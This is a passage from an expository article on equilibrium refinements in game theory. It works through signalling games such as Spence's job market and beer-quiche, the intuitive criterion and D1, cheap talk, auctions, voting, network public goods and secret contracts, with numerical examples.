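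Every profile that is a refined best response to itself is a Nash equilibrium, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one exists. Balkenborg and colleagues show that this refinement can include equilibria that are not perfect and exclude some that are. For example, it can exclude an equilibrium that is a Kohlberg-Mertens stable set by itself, because one player's equilibrium strategy earns her the same as a mixture of two others.

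### Persistent retracts and minimal asymptotically stable faces

Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet had arrived at similar sets in 1984 without using dynamics. Their persistent retracts are the minimal sets, made up of some strategies for each player, that contain at least one best response for each player to every profile in or near the set. Balkenborg and colleagues prove that persistent retracts are exactly the minimal sets closed under refined best responses. Every curb set contains a persistent retract, and every persistent retract contains a Kohlberg-Mertens stable set.

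Balkenborg and colleagues also define a minimal asymptotically stable face. A face is the set of all profiles in which each player mixes only over a chosen set of their pure strategies. It is minimal if it is asymptotically stable under one of the suitable correspondences and no smaller face inside it is asymptotically stable under any of them. Every finite game has one, because the set of all profiles is an asymptotically stable face and there are finitely many faces.

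Every persistent retract contains such a face, which can be strictly smaller, as a four-player game shows. Players 1 and 2 play matching pennies, where player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ. Player 3 has a strategy U that is strictly dominated. Player 4 gets 0 from A, and does better with B only if

u(1 − ab) > a + b,

where u is the probability of U, and a and b are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. B is therefore a refined best response when player 3 never uses U and the first two both choose tails, so the persistent retract must include B.

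But play leaves this region almost immediately. Player 2 moves toward heads, so b is at least 1 − e^(−t), while u shrinks. If u starts at 0.01, B stops being a best response by time 0.01, and its share has grown by less than one percentage point by then. The face without B is therefore asymptotically stable.

None of these sets is a refinement in the strict sense, because they can contain profiles that aren't equilibria. In matching pennies, the whole game is the only curb set, the only persistent retract and the only minimal asymptotically stable face, and it includes the profile in which both players choose heads, which isn't an equilibrium.

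Kalai and Samet's persistent equilibria are the Nash equilibria that lie in a persistent retract. They do form a refinement, and every game has at least one. In the coordination games, this refinement rules out the mixed equilibrium, as minimal curb sets do. In the rock-paper-scissors game where the loser gets −2, however, the only persistent retract is the whole game, so the equal mixture is a persistent equilibrium even though best-response dynamics moves away from it.

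## Which equilibria do refinements select in signalling games?

In a signalling game, the sender has private information, called her type, which nature draws from a commonly known distribution. She chooses a message, and the receiver, who sees the message but not the type, then chooses an action. Both players' payoffs can depend on the type, the message and the action. The receiver's action depends on his beliefs about the type, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine those beliefs after a message that no type sends. These games therefore tend to have many equilibria, and most refinements for them restrict the receiver's beliefs after such messages.

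### Spence's job market

The standard example comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In a simple version, a worker knows her productivity, which is 1 with probability λ and 2 otherwise. She chooses an amount of education e, which costs her e if her productivity is low and e/2 if it is high. Education doesn't make her more productive. Employers see e and compete for her, so they pay a wage equal to her expected productivity. Her payoff is the wage minus the cost of education.

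In a separating equilibrium, the two types choose different amounts of education, so employers can tell them apart.

- The low type earns 1 and chooses no education, because employers never pay less than 1 whatever they believe.
- The low type must not gain by copying the high type's education, e_H. This requires 2 − e_H ≤ 1, so e_H is at least 1.
- The high type must not gain by giving up education and earning 1. This requires 2 − e_H/2 ≥ 1, so e_H is at most 2.

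Every e_H from 1 to 2 gives an equilibrium in which employers pay 1 to anyone with less education than e_H.

In a pooling equilibrium, both types choose the same amount of education, ê, and earn the average productivity, 2 − λ. This amount can be anything from 0 to 1 − λ, because above that the low type would rather get no education and earn 1. If half of all workers are low types, ê can be as high as 1/2. There are also equilibria in which a type randomizes.

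Sequential equilibrium, which requires every action to be optimal for some consistent belief, removes none of these outcomes. Paying 1 after an unexpected choice is optimal if employers think the worker is a low type. That belief is consistent because low types might be far more likely than high types to make this mistake. Sequential equilibrium rules out only wages that no belief could justify, such as paying nothing to a worker without education.

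### The intuitive criterion

In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, Cho and Kreps (1987) considered messages that nobody sends in a given equilibrium. They proposed restricting beliefs after such a message by asking who could gain from sending it.

1. Rule out every type that would get less than her equilibrium payoff from this message even if the receiver responded in the way she likes best, among the responses that are optimal for some belief.
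2. Suppose the receiver believes that the message came from one of the remaining types. If one of them would then get more than her equilibrium payoff whichever optimal response he chose, the equilibrium fails the test.

If step 1 rules out every type, the test places no restriction on beliefs.

In the separating equilibrium with e_H = 1.6, the low type gets 1 and the high type gets 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If a worker unexpectedly chooses e = 1.2, employers should conclude that she is a high type and pay her 2, because a low type would get at most 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 she gets in equilibrium. A high type would therefore get 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 by deviating, so the equilibrium fails. The same argument rules out every e_H above 1.

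Suppose half of the workers are low types and everyone pools at e = 0, earning 1.5. Employers pay at most 2, so choosing e = 0.8 would give a low type at most 1.2 and a high type up to 1.6. Only a high type could gain by deviating, so this equilibrium fails too. In general, whenever both types sometimes choose the same education level and earn a wage w, a high type can raise her education by an amount between 2 − w and 2(2 − w). The extra education costs a low type more than 2 − w, the largest possible wage increase, but costs a high type less.

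Separation at e_H = 1 survives the test because employers can still attribute any education level between 0 and 1 to a low type, who would gain from choosing it if they paid her 2. Neither type could gain from a level above 1. The test therefore leaves a single outcome, in which the low type gets 1 and the high type gets 1.5. This is the Riley outcome, the separating equilibrium with the least wasted education.

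### Why three types need a stronger test

Suppose there is also a third type with productivity 3, for whom education costs e/3, and the three types are equally likely. In the Riley outcome, they choose education levels 0, 1 and 3 and get payoffs of 1, 1.5 and 2. In another equilibrium, types 1 and 2 both choose no education and get 1.5, while type 3 still chooses 3 and gets 3 − 1 = 2.

This second equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion because type 2 cannot be sure of gaining by distinguishing herself from type 1. Employers can rule out type 1 only if e is above 1.5, because type 1 might hope for a wage of 3. But type 2 can count on a wage of only 2, so she gains for sure only if 2 − e/2 is above 1.5, which requires e to be below 1.

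Cho and Kreps also used a stricter test, D1. It rules out a type as the sender of an unexpected message if some other type would strictly gain from sending it under every response that leaves the first type at least as well off as in equilibrium. Suppose a worker unexpectedly chooses e = 0.8.

| Productivity | Equilibrium payoff | Lowest wage that makes e = 0.8 as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
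| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.27 |

Type 2 gains from deviating at every wage that would tempt either of the other types to deviate, so employers must believe the worker is type 2 and pay her 2. Her payoff is then 1.6, so the equilibrium fails.

Divinity, which Banks and Sobel (1987) introduced, is less drastic. As Sobel (2007) describes it in *Signaling Games*, if one type is tempted to send a message by more responses than another type is, the message must not lower the odds of the first type relative to the second. Here employers must think type 2 at least as likely as type 3, and type 3 at least as likely as type 1. The expected productivity is then at least 2, so divinity also removes this equilibrium.

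Cho and Kreps showed that D1 leaves only the Riley outcome in Spence's model, however many types there are. If several types choose the same education, a slightly larger amount is most tempting to the most productive of them. Under D1, employers attribute the larger amount to her, so she would deviate to get a clearly higher wage for slightly more education.

D1 can select a wasteful equilibrium if education has a maximum. Suppose again that the two types are equally likely, but that nobody can get more than 0.4 units of education. The types can't separate, since that requires at least 1 unit. The intuitive criterion allows pooling at any amount up to 0.4, because nobody can choose enough education to rule out a low type. Under D1, anyone who chooses slightly more than the pooling amount is taken to be a high type, so only pooling at 0.4 survives. Everyone then gets the maximum education,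 although it reveals nothing about their type. Such pooling by the highest types is a general feature of the class of games in Cho and Sobel (1990), *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*.

### Beer and quiche

Cho and Kreps's best-known example concerns a sender who is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp with probability 0.1. She chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. The receiver sees her choice and decides whether to challenge her to a duel, which he wants to do only if the probability that she is a wimp is at least 1/2. The sender gets 1 for eating the breakfast she prefers and 2 for avoiding a duel.

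| | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wimp | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The types can't separate, because a wimp who revealed herself by eating quiche would get 1, when she could get 2 by drinking beer. The game has two pooling outcomes. In one, both types drink beer, and the receiver would duel anyone who ate quiche. In the other, both eat quiche, and he would duel anyone who drank beer. He doesn't duel in either case, because both types make the same choice and the sender is still a wimp with probability only 0.1.

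Both are sequential equilibrium outcomes, but the quiche outcome requires the receiver to treat beer as a sign of weakness. The wimp already gets 3 from quiche and could get at most 2 from beer, so under the intuitive criterion the receiver must attribute beer to the surly type. The receiver then doesn't duel, the surly type gets 3 from beer instead of 2 from quiche, and the quiche outcome fails the criterion.

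The outcome in which both types drink beer passes the intuitive criterion. The surly type already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from quiche, so the receiver attributes quiche to the wimp and duels. The wimp prefers quiche, but switching to it would give her 1, less than the 2 she gets from beer.

### Why the tests always leave an outcome

Even D1 can leave equilibria that look unreasonable. In *Lecture 3*, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in which a firm knows its quality and decides whether to hire a worker. If hired, the worker chooses how hard to work and wants to match his effort to the firm's quality. The firm gets 0 if it doesn't hire, and the table shows its payoffs if it does.

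| Firm's quality | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Low | 4 | 1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium no firm hires, because the worker would assume that a firm that hired him was of low quality, and so he would make little effort. D1 rules out the low-quality firm only if one of the other types gains from hiring under every response that leaves the low-quality firm indifferent. Neither type does. If the worker chooses high effort with probability 1/5 and low effort otherwise, the low-quality firm is indifferent, the high-quality firm gains 1.6 and the medium-quality firm loses 1.6. If he is equally likely to choose medium and low effort, the low-quality firm is again indifferent, but the medium-quality firm gains 1 and the high-quality firm loses 0.5. D1 therefore doesn't rule out the low-quality firm.

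But every response that leaves the low-quality firm indifferent between hiring and not hiring makes at least one of the other two firms gain from hiring, so it can't be part of an equilibrium in which nobody hires. Hiring is therefore never even weakly optimal for the low-quality firm in this outcome, and the "never a weak best response" test rules it out as the firm that hires. The worker then expects medium or high quality and makes at least medium effort, so every firm wants to hire.

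This is Kohlberg and Mertens's requirement that a solution survive the deletion of strategies that are not best responses to any equilibrium in it. It also explains why the tests never remove every outcome from a generic finite signalling game, as Cho and Sobel describe:

1. With generic payoffs, some strategically stable set lies within a single outcome.
2. Suppose the test rules out type t for an unsent message m. Then no equilibrium in the set makes it optimal for t to send m.
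3. We can therefore delete that option, and the set still contains a stable set of the smaller game. Repeat this for every type and message that the test rules out.
4. In the game that remains, only the types that passed the test can send m. The receiver's response to m must be optimal for some belief about those types, and it still deters them all.
5. The intuitive criterion and D1 rule out a type only when the stricter test does, so the stable outcome passes all three.

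The converse is false, since some generic finite games have outcomes that pass all three tests but are not stable. Cho and Sobel prove that D1 and stability coincide for generic finite games if all sender types rank the receiver's responses, including mixed ones, in the same way. The types share a ranking in Spence's model, because everyone prefers a higher expected wage. They do not in the hiring game, where a high-quality firm prefers an even chance of high or low effort to medium effort for certain, while a medium-quality firm prefers medium effort.

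The existence argument doesn't cover infinite games, and van Damme's signalling game has no sequential equilibrium to test. Cho and Sobel therefore construct a D1 equilibrium directly for their class of games with a continuum of messages.

### When low types are rare

Suppose that only 1% of workers in the two-type model are low types. Without education, everybody could earn 1.99. In the Riley outcome, the low type gets 1 and the high type gets 1.5. If there were no low types, the high type would get 2 with no education. Any share of low types, however small, therefore lowers her payoff by half a unit in the Riley outcome.

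The intuitive criterion rules out pooling at zero because a high type could choose e = 0.015. A low type would get at most 1.985 from this, less than the 1.99 she gets from pooling, while a high type would get 1.9925 if employers paid her 2.

Cho and Kreps report an objection to this reasoning from Joseph Stiglitz. If employers expect high types to choose 0.015, they should infer that a worker without education is a low type and pay her 1. Low types would then choose 0.015 too. The wage there would fall to 1.99, leaving the high type with 1.9825, less than she had at the start. The criterion changes employers' beliefs about the unexpected choice but not about the usual one.

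The objection has much less force in the beer-quiche game. If surly senders switch to beer, quiche reveals a wimp, so wimps switch to beer as well. A beer drinker is then surly with probability 0.9, so the receiver still doesn't duel and surly senders keep their gain.

George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite built a refinement on this objection in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993). They argue that the receiver should interpret an unexpected message by looking for another equilibrium in which some types send it. Roughly, that equilibrium defeats the original one if all the types that send the message there do at least as well as before, at least one does better, and the receiver's original beliefs about the message don't fit those types having sent it.

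When 1% of workers are low types, both types prefer pooling on a tiny amount of education to the Riley outcome, so that equilibrium defeats it, and pooling at zero education is undefeated. If more than half of workers are low types, the pooled wage is below 1.5, so the high type prefers to separate and the Riley outcome is undefeated.

The refinement therefore gives a sensible answer in both cases, but its guarantees are weaker. Mailath and colleagues prove existence for a broad class of signalling games, but Sobel points out that refinements of this kind lack the general existence property of D1. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, adds that undefeated equilibrium typically does not select a single outcome in Spence-type games.

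Zeng's own proposal also compares whole equilibria, but it accounts for how one type's departure changes what the others want. Suppose three types with productivities 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. If nobody gets education, everyone earns 2.1. In another equilibrium, types 2 and 3 choose an education level of about 1.69 and earn 2.69, which leaves type 2 with 1.85 and type 3 with 2.13 after the cost of education. Type 3 prefers this equilibrium, while type 2 prefers the one without education. But if type 3 leaves the pool, the wage without education falls to 1.36, and type 2 is better off leaving too.

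Zeng calls the second equilibrium more persuasive for this reason, and proves that in Spence-type games the most persuasive outcome is the one the highest type likes best. Here, type 3 gains 0.03 from this selection, while type 1 loses 1.1 and type 2 loses 0.25. Other signalling games may have no most persuasive equilibrium, because the comparisons can form a cycle.

D1 has defenders too. Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, consider deviations that the receiver can attribute to exactly one set of types, namely those who gain from deviating whatever he believes about which of them he faces. They show that, in the Spence-type class, only the Riley outcome is immune to such deviations. A defender can also treat the deviation as an isolated event. If one worker unexpectedly chooses 0.015, employers have little reason to change what they pay the thousands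 who still choose zero. Stiglitz's objection concerns what happens after everyone has learned to expect the deviation.

### Who decides what an unexpected message means?

These tests assume that the sender can predict how the receiver will interpret an unexpected message. Cho and Kreps motivated this assumption with an imaginary speech in which the beer drinker explains that a wimp would have had no reason to choose beer. One could reply that if players can make such speeches, the game should include them.

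*The epistemic spirit of divinity* (2022) tries to derive divinity from explicit assumptions about how the players reason, but arrives at a weaker solution. Different receivers may hold different beliefs after the same unexpected message. The receiver must also consider that a type who wanted to deviate might have preferred another deviation. D1 and divinity apply to each unsent message separately, so they don't account for that possibility.

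Tommaso Denti avoided unexpected messages in 2021 by assuming that the receiver must pay a small cost to observe the sender's choice. Wolitzky applies this to beer and quiche. Surly senders would eat quiche only if beer were more likely to lead to a duel. A receiver won't pay to detect something that never happens, so duels would have to occur in equilibrium. Wimps, who like quiche, would then always eat it. Any evidence that led to a duel would therefore make a surly sender more likely, and the receiver would put the probability of a wimp at 0.1 or less, which is too low for him to want a duel. So surly senders always drink beer. As the cost of observation goes to zero, the equilibria in which the receiver pays attention converge to the beer outcome.

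### Learning what messages mean

Drew Fudenberg and Kevin He (2018) base their refinement on players' experience instead of on speeches. In their model, large populations of long-lived senders and receivers meet at random and don't know how the other side plays. Patient senders try out messages early in life because what they learn may be useful later. Receivers therefore see each message occasionally and learn which types of sender tend to send it.

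Types with more to gain from a message experiment with it more. If a message is strictly best for one type whenever it is at least weakly best for another, the first type sends it at least as often while learning. Once receivers have seen enough of these experiments, the odds they assign to the first type relative to the second after seeing the message are no lower than the prior odds. This restriction is close to divinity, but it comes from players' behaviour instead of from an argument about how receivers should interpret a message.

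In the beer-quiche game, surly senders try beer at least as often as wimps do. Receivers learn that a beer drinker is a wimp with probability at most 0.1, so they don't duel. Surly senders discover this, so the outcome in which both types choose quiche can't last.

Daniel Clark and Fudenberg (2021) added communication, so that senders can say what type they are. An outcome must satisfy their solution concept, justified communication equilibrium, to be a stable result of learning when receivers initially trust what senders say and senders play many more times than receivers. Wolitzky describes it as the "never a weak best response" test, except that the receivers as a group may mix responses that are optimal for different beliefs, because receivers with different experience may disagree.

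It is always stricter than the intuitive criterion. It selects the same outcomes as D1 if all sender types have the same preferences over the receiver's actions, including the same attitude to risk. Spence's workers meet this condition, so in finite versions of the model the learning argument supports the Riley outcome even when low types are rare. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about trust, because employers must be inclined to believe a high type who tries a little education and says that she is a high type.

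### Laboratory tests

Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested the intuitive criterion in the laboratory in 1992. Jeffrey Banks, Colin Camerer and David Porter followed in 1994 with games that distinguished between successively stricter refinements. Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, report that this early work supported the criterion, but it didn't explain all the equilibrium behaviour that lasted.

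Schmidt and Buell's own experiment set the intuitive criterion against undefeated equilibrium. A firm knows whether its market is big or small and decides how many stores to open. An investor sees the number of stores and gives the firm a high, low or average valuation. In one of the six scenarios, the market is big with probability 0.65, and the firm's payoffs in dollars are:

| | Small market | Big market |
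|---|---|---|
| Separating: 4 stores if small, 7 if big | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Pooling at 5 stores, average valuation | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Deviating to 6 stores, high valuation | 0.59 | 0.89 |

Both types prefer pooling, so pooling is the undefeated equilibrium. Pooling fails the intuitive criterion, because only a firm with a big market could benefit from opening 6 stores.

The 228 participants each played 12 rounds, once as the firm and once as the investor in every scenario, with a new anonymous partner each round. They received $15 plus an average bonus of $10.37. Each firm had three options, so random choices would match each prediction a third of the time. Firms' choices matched undefeated equilibrium 63.5% of the time overall, and 55.7% to 71.1% of the time in each scenario. They matched the intuitive criterion 17.1% to 29.4% of the time, which is below chance. Participants who said they understood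 the game well were especially likely to follow undefeated equilibrium, and firms that followed it earned more.

This is strong evidence against using the intuitive criterion to predict behaviour in such games. It is weaker evidence for the reasoning behind undefeated equilibrium, because in every scenario that refinement selected the outcome that gave both types of firm a higher payoff. Participants who were just looking for a good payoff would have made the same choices. A sharper test would include games in which the two types prefer different equilibria.

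### When messages cost nothing

The tests rule out no equilibrium outcome in cheap-talk games, which are *signaling games* where messages are free, as in ordinary conversation. Given any equilibrium, we can let the receiver treat each unused message exactly like one that senders already use, and let those senders randomize between the two. The outcome stays the same, but no message is unexpected, so there are no beliefs left to restrict. *Selecting cheap talk equilibria* makes the same point about every refinement based on strategic stability.

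In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the sender knows a number t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants his action to equal t, the sender wants it to equal t + 0.1, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal. In one equilibrium, the receiver ignores the message and chooses 0.5. In the other, the sender reveals only whether t is above 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.65 if it is and 0.15 if it isn't. At t = 0.3 the sender's ideal action is 0.4, halfway between the two, so she is indifferent between them. At every other t she prefers the action that follows from telling the truth.

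Joseph Farrell proposed rejecting an equilibrium if some set of types could credibly say "my type is in this set", meaning that exactly those types would gain if the receiver believed it. This test is too strict because it can reject every equilibrium. In the equilibrium with two messages, the types above about 0.633 could identify themselves in this way and raise the action from 0.65 to about 0.82. The other equilibrium fails the test too.

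Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Sobel proposed a milder condition, that the lowest type should not prefer to reveal her type. If the receiver knew that t was 0, he would choose 0, which is 0.1 away from the sender's ideal action. She does better than this in the equilibrium with two messages, where he chooses 0.15, which is 0.05 away, and worse in the equilibrium where he ignores messages and chooses 0.5, which is 0.4 away. The condition therefore selects the equilibrium with more communication, and Sobel's survey reports that it does so in the leading versions of the model.

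De Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal (2015), in *Equilibrium selection in experimental cheap talk games*, measure an equilibrium's vulnerability by how often credible deviations would occur and how large they would be, instead of only accepting or rejecting the equilibrium. Their criterion accounts for the results of several cheap-talk experiments in which play settled on an equilibrium, including some where other criteria make no prediction.

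## What do refinements select in auctions, voting, public goods and coordination games?

Bidders and voters, like the incumbent in the entry game, often have several plans that give the same payoff as long as nobody else changes theirs. A bidder who is sure to lose can bid any low amount, and a voter who can't change the result can vote for anything, so these games have many implausible equilibria. Removing weakly dominated strategies is the simplest remedy and is sometimes enough.

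### Auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Ann and 6 to Bob. If Bob bids 20 and Ann bids 0, Bob wins, pays nothing and gains 6. To win, Ann would have to bid more than 20 and pay 20 for something worth 10 to her. Neither can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium, although the seller gets nothing and the item goes to the person who values it less.

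Both bids are weakly dominated. Bidding 20 instead of 6 changes Bob's result only if Ann bids between 6 and 20, and then he wins and pays more than his value of 6. Bidding 0 instead of 10 changes Ann's result only if Bob bids less than 10, and then she loses an auction she could have won at a profit. Any bid other than the bidder's own value is weakly dominated for the same reason. In the only equilibrium without weakly dominated bids, Ann bids 10 and Bob bids 6, so Ann wins and pays 6.

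Weak dominance is not enough in the auctions that sell advertising positions on web pages. The highest bidder gets the position with the most clicks, the next bidder gets the second position, and so on. Each pays the next-highest bid for every click. Milgrom and Mollner (2017), in *Equilibrium Selection in Auctions and High Stakes Games*, give this example:

| | Value per click | Bid | Clicks | Price per click | Payoff |
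|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Bidder 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Bidder 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These bids form a proper equilibrium. If bidder 3 is the only one likely to make a mistake, bidder 2 should outbid him up to a price of 1. At that price, bidder 2 earns 2(2 − 1) = 2 from the second position, the same as from getting the last position for free. Properness allows this assumption because it compares only mistakes made by the same player.

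But bidder 2 would earn 4(2 − 1) = 4 in the top position at the price bidder 1 pays, more than the 3 she gets. Bidder 1 could also lower his bid from 2 to 1.05 without reducing his payoff. If he did, and bidder 2 had bid 1.1, she would get the top position and earn 4(2 − 1.05) = 3.8.

Milgrom and Mollner's refinement, test-set equilibrium, accounts for this possibility. The test set of an equilibrium contains the equilibrium and every profile in which one player switches to another best response. A test-set equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player's strategy is weakly dominated, either in the whole game or when the others' play is limited to the test set. This rules out bidder 2's bid of 1, because a slightly higher bid never does worse in the test set and does better if bidder 1 lowers his bid far enough.

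Milgrom and Mollner justify the condition with a model in which each player proposes a strategy, reviews it, and can replace it at a small cost. Players correct mistakes that would lower their payoffs, but they don't replace one best response with another, because they would gain nothing to offset the cost. The most likely deviation from equilibrium is therefore a single player using a different best response.

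Every pure test-set equilibrium of the advertising auction is locally envy-free, meaning that no bidder would prefer the next position up at the price its occupant pays. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz introduced this condition in 2007 specifically for these auctions. The condition ensures that bidders who value clicks more get better positions.

The example has no pure test-set equilibrium, however. Bidder 3 has to bid at least 0.5 to avoid envying bidder 2, and bidder 2 then has to bid at least 1.25 to avoid envying bidder 1. But any bid above 1 by bidder 2 fails, because bidder 3 can raise his bid to just below hers at no cost to himself. She would then pay more than 1 for the second position, when she would be better off with the last position for free. If the second position attracted 3 clicks instead of 2, bidder 2 could bid anything from 1 to 4/3, and a pure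 test-set equilibrium would exist. Milgrom and Mollner also construct a finite three-player game whose only Nash equilibrium fails the test, so a test-set equilibrium may not exist even when mixed strategies are allowed.

Too many equilibria can survive the usual refinements in a second-price auction with an uncertain value. An item is worth either 0 or 1 to both bidders, with equal probability, and only one bidder knows which. The informed bidder bids the true value, and the uninformed bidder can bid anything between 0 and 1. None of these bids is weakly dominated, and if there are only finitely many possible bids, the only strategically stable set contains all of these equilibria.

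Test-set equilibrium leaves only bids of 0 and 1. Suppose the uninformed bidder bids 0.4. When the item is worthless, the informed bidder can bid 0.2 at no cost, and the uninformed bidder would then pay 0.2 for it. Bidding 0 avoids this. When the item is worth 1, the informed bidder can bid 0.7 at no cost, and the uninformed bidder could then have gained 0.3 by bidding 1. The two surviving equilibria give the seller average revenues of 0 and 0.5, and the equilibria between them give every revenue in between. The refinement therefore removes nearly all the equilibria but leaves the lowest and highest possible revenues unchanged.

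Test-set equilibrium is more informative in the menu auction that Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied in 1986, where bidders offer payments that depend on the auctioneer's decision. Suppose a project would cost the auctioneer 8 and be worth 6 to each of two bidders. If both offer nothing, the project fails, and this is an equilibrium because neither would pay 8 alone. Offering nothing isn't weakly dominated, because the other bidder might pay for everything. But the other bidder could offer 5 without changing the outcome, and a bidder who offered 4 would then secure the project and a profit of 2. Offering 4 is therefore better than offering nothing in the test set. Milgrom and Mollner prove that in every test-set equilibrium of a menu auction, the auctioneer makes the decision with the largest total value.

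### Voting

Three voters choose among A, B and C. The option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Every voter gets 10 from A, 9 from B and 0 from C. If all three vote for C, no voter can change the result alone, so the unanimous vote for the worst option is an equilibrium. Voting for A weakly dominates voting for C, since it never does worse and does better when the other two voters choose different options. Eliminating weakly dominated votes rules out this equilibrium.

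It doesn't remove the equilibrium in which everyone votes for B, although all three prefer A. The table shows one voter's payoff.

| The other two votes | Voting for A | Voting for B |
|---|---|---|
| B and B | 9 | 9 |
| A and B | 10 | 9 |
| B and C | 6.33 | 9 |

If the other two votes are for B and C, voting for A creates a three-way tie, so voting for B is better. A unanimous vote for B is a perfect equilibrium because the others might be as likely to vote for C by mistake as for A. It is also a test-set equilibrium because the test set includes both mistakes.

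Properness rules out the equilibrium in which everyone votes for B. When the others almost always vote for B, a mistaken vote for A always earns more on average than a mistaken vote for C, so voters must vote for C by mistake far less often. The middle row of the table is then much more likely than the last, which makes voting for A better than voting for B. Here properness removes an equilibrium that the test-set condition keeps, the reverse of what happened in the advertising auction. With only two options, weak dominance is enough to rule out unanimity for the worse one.

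### Public goods in a network

*Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) studies people whose efforts also benefit their neighbours, as when someone shares what she has learned. Suppose each person wants a total of 1 unit of effort from herself and her neighbours. She makes up any shortfall and contributes nothing if her neighbours already provide 1 or more. Each effort from 0 to 1 is the only best response to some total from the neighbours, so weak dominance removes none of the equilibria.

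A dynamic test can separate the equilibria. All players repeatedly switch to a best response at the same time, and we keep only the equilibria that are asymptotically stable under this process.

Two linked players have a continuum of equilibria, one for each pair of efforts that adds up to 1. None is asymptotically stable. If play moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.5), both players reduce their efforts, which gives (0.5, 0.4). The total is now too low, so both raise their efforts and return to (0.6, 0.5), and the cycle repeats forever.

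Now suppose that a centre is linked to two leaves, which are not linked to each other. There are two equilibria. Either the centre contributes 1 and the leaves nothing, or each leaf contributes 1 and the centre nothing. Start near the first one, with 0.9 from the centre and 0.1 from each leaf:

| Round | Centre | Each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
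| 8 | 0 | 1 |

The disturbance doubles every two rounds because the centre responds to the combined effort of both leaves. Play ends at the second equilibrium, which is asymptotically stable. If each leaf's effort falls to 0.9, the centre still receives 1.8 and has no reason to contribute, so the leaves return to 1.

Keeping only the asymptotically stable equilibria thus leaves none for the pair and removes one of the two for a centre with two leaves. Bramoullé and Kranton found the general condition for an equilibrium to be asymptotically stable, which is that each person contributes either 1 or nothing, and everyone who contributes nothing has at least two neighbours who contribute.

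Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, avoid the case where no equilibrium passes by testing whole components of equilibria and letting people adjust gradually, as in continuous-time best-response dynamics. Under these dynamics, the two linked players start at (0.6, 0.5) and reduce their efforts at the same rate until they reach (0.55, 0.45). Play returns to the component, though not to the equilibrium it left. Bervoets and Faure prove that every network has at least one component that attracts play in this way. Of the 11.7 million ten-player networks they checked, 68% have exactly one. In the network with a centre and two leaves, the only such component is the equilibrium in which the leaves contribute.

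Benefits can also flow in one direction, for example from upstream to downstream users of a river. For this case, *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves that an equilibrium can still be asymptotically stable only if everyone contributes either 1 or nothing, no contributor benefits from another, and everyone else benefits from at least one contributor. Graph theorists call such a set of contributors a kernel.

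Some directed networks have no kernel, such as a circle of three players in which each benefits only from the one before her. The only equilibrium there is for each to contribute 1/2, so no equilibrium is asymptotically stable. A network without cycles has exactly one kernel, and a simple procedure finds it. Players who benefit from nobody must contribute 1, those who benefit from them contribute nothing, and the same reasoning applies to whoever is left. Huang and colleagues show that the resulting equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

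In a directed network, two contributing neighbours are enough for asymptotic stability but no longer necessary. If player 1 benefits from player 2 but not the reverse, the only equilibrium is (0, 1), and it is asymptotically stable although player 1 has only one contributing neighbour. Making the link mutual preserves this equilibrium, as Huang and colleagues prove for all such changes. But (0, 1) then belongs to a continuum of equilibria, so it is no longer asymptotically stable.

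### Secret contracts

When a supplier makes secret offers to several retailers, each retailer has to guess what the supplier offered the others. *Equilibrium Selection in Sequential Games with Imperfect Information* (Eguia, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two retailers. The supplier has no costs and offers each retailer a price of either 7 or, say, 16 per unit. Each retailer buys up to three units without knowing the other's price, and the price that consumers pay falls as the retailers sell more.

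| Total units sold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price | 21 | 20 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 6 |

The game has two symmetric pure equilibrium outcomes. In one, both retailers buy two units at 7 each, so the supplier gets 28. In the other, both buy one unit at 16, so the supplier gets 32. Both are sequential equilibrium outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what a retailer believes after an unexpected offer.

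Under passive beliefs, she assumes that the other retailer received the expected offer.

- **The low-price equilibrium survives.** A retailer who is unexpectedly offered 16 thinks that the other is still buying two units. Buying one would bring the consumer price down to 15, so she refuses, and the supplier loses by asking for more.
- **The high-price equilibrium fails.** A retailer who is unexpectedly offered 7 thinks that the other is still buying one unit. Three units would earn her 3(14 − 7) = 21 and two would earn 2(15 − 7) = 16, so she buys three. The supplier then gets 21 + 16 = 37, more than 32.

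Under symmetric beliefs, a retailer who receives an unexpected offer assumes that the other retailer received the same one, which reverses the result. A retailer who is offered 7 expects the other to buy two units, so she buys only two. The supplier gets at most 30 and has no reason to cut the price. In the low-price equilibrium, a retailer who is offered 16 expects the other to refuse, so she buys, and the supplier gains by raising the price.

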